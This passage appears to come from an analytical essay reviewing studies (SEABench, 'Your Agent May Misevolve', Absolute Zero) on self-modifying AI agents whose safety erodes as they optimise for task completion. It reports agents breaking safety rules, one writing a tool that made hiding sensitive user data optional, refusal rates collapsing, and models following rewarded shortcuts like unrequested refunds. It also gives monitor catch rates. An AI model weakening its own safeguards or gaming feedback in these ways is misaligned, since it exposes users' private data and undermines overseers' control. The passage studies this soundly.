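Agents have already made changes of this kind. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) had language models act as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to emails, calendars, health records and other files. Some agents could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after feedback, while otherwise identical agents could not. In the cases selected for the main comparison, the self-changing agents completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed ones. But they broke safety rules in 43.9% of those tasks, while the fixed agents never did. One agent wrote a tool that made hiding sensitive details optional instead of automatic. A certificate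 based on task completion would have favoured many of the self-changing agents' changes.

The contrast between 43.9% and zero exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for cases in which the self-changing agent failed and the fixed one stayed safe. Across all the cases tried during that search, the self-changing agent failed in 32% and the fixed one in 24%. These are not everyday rates either, because the search targeted failures. The eight-point difference is still good evidence that self-changes can reduce safety without anyone intending it. A monitor that read one model's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

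In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a larger decline in a coding agent that summarised strategies from its past work. After three rounds on ordinary programming problems, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. They also tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which one model invents coding problems that it can learn from and then solves them. This is the closest of these experiments to open-ended search. All the models became less safe. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

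All of these agents had objectives. Absolute Zero chooses problems for their learnability, but it still rewards correct solutions, and the other agents changed to complete tasks better. The experiments show that selecting for one measure can erode a quality that the measure leaves out. It is reasonable to infer that the same would happen if the measure were novelty, survival or a judge's approval, because those measures don't protect safety either, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

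These results don't directly show how more capable agents would behave, and the evidence so far shows no clear trend. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models made-up records of past work in which a shortcut, such as offering refunds that customers hadn't asked for, had earned good feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stronger models, followed such shortcuts most often, while GPT-5 did so least.
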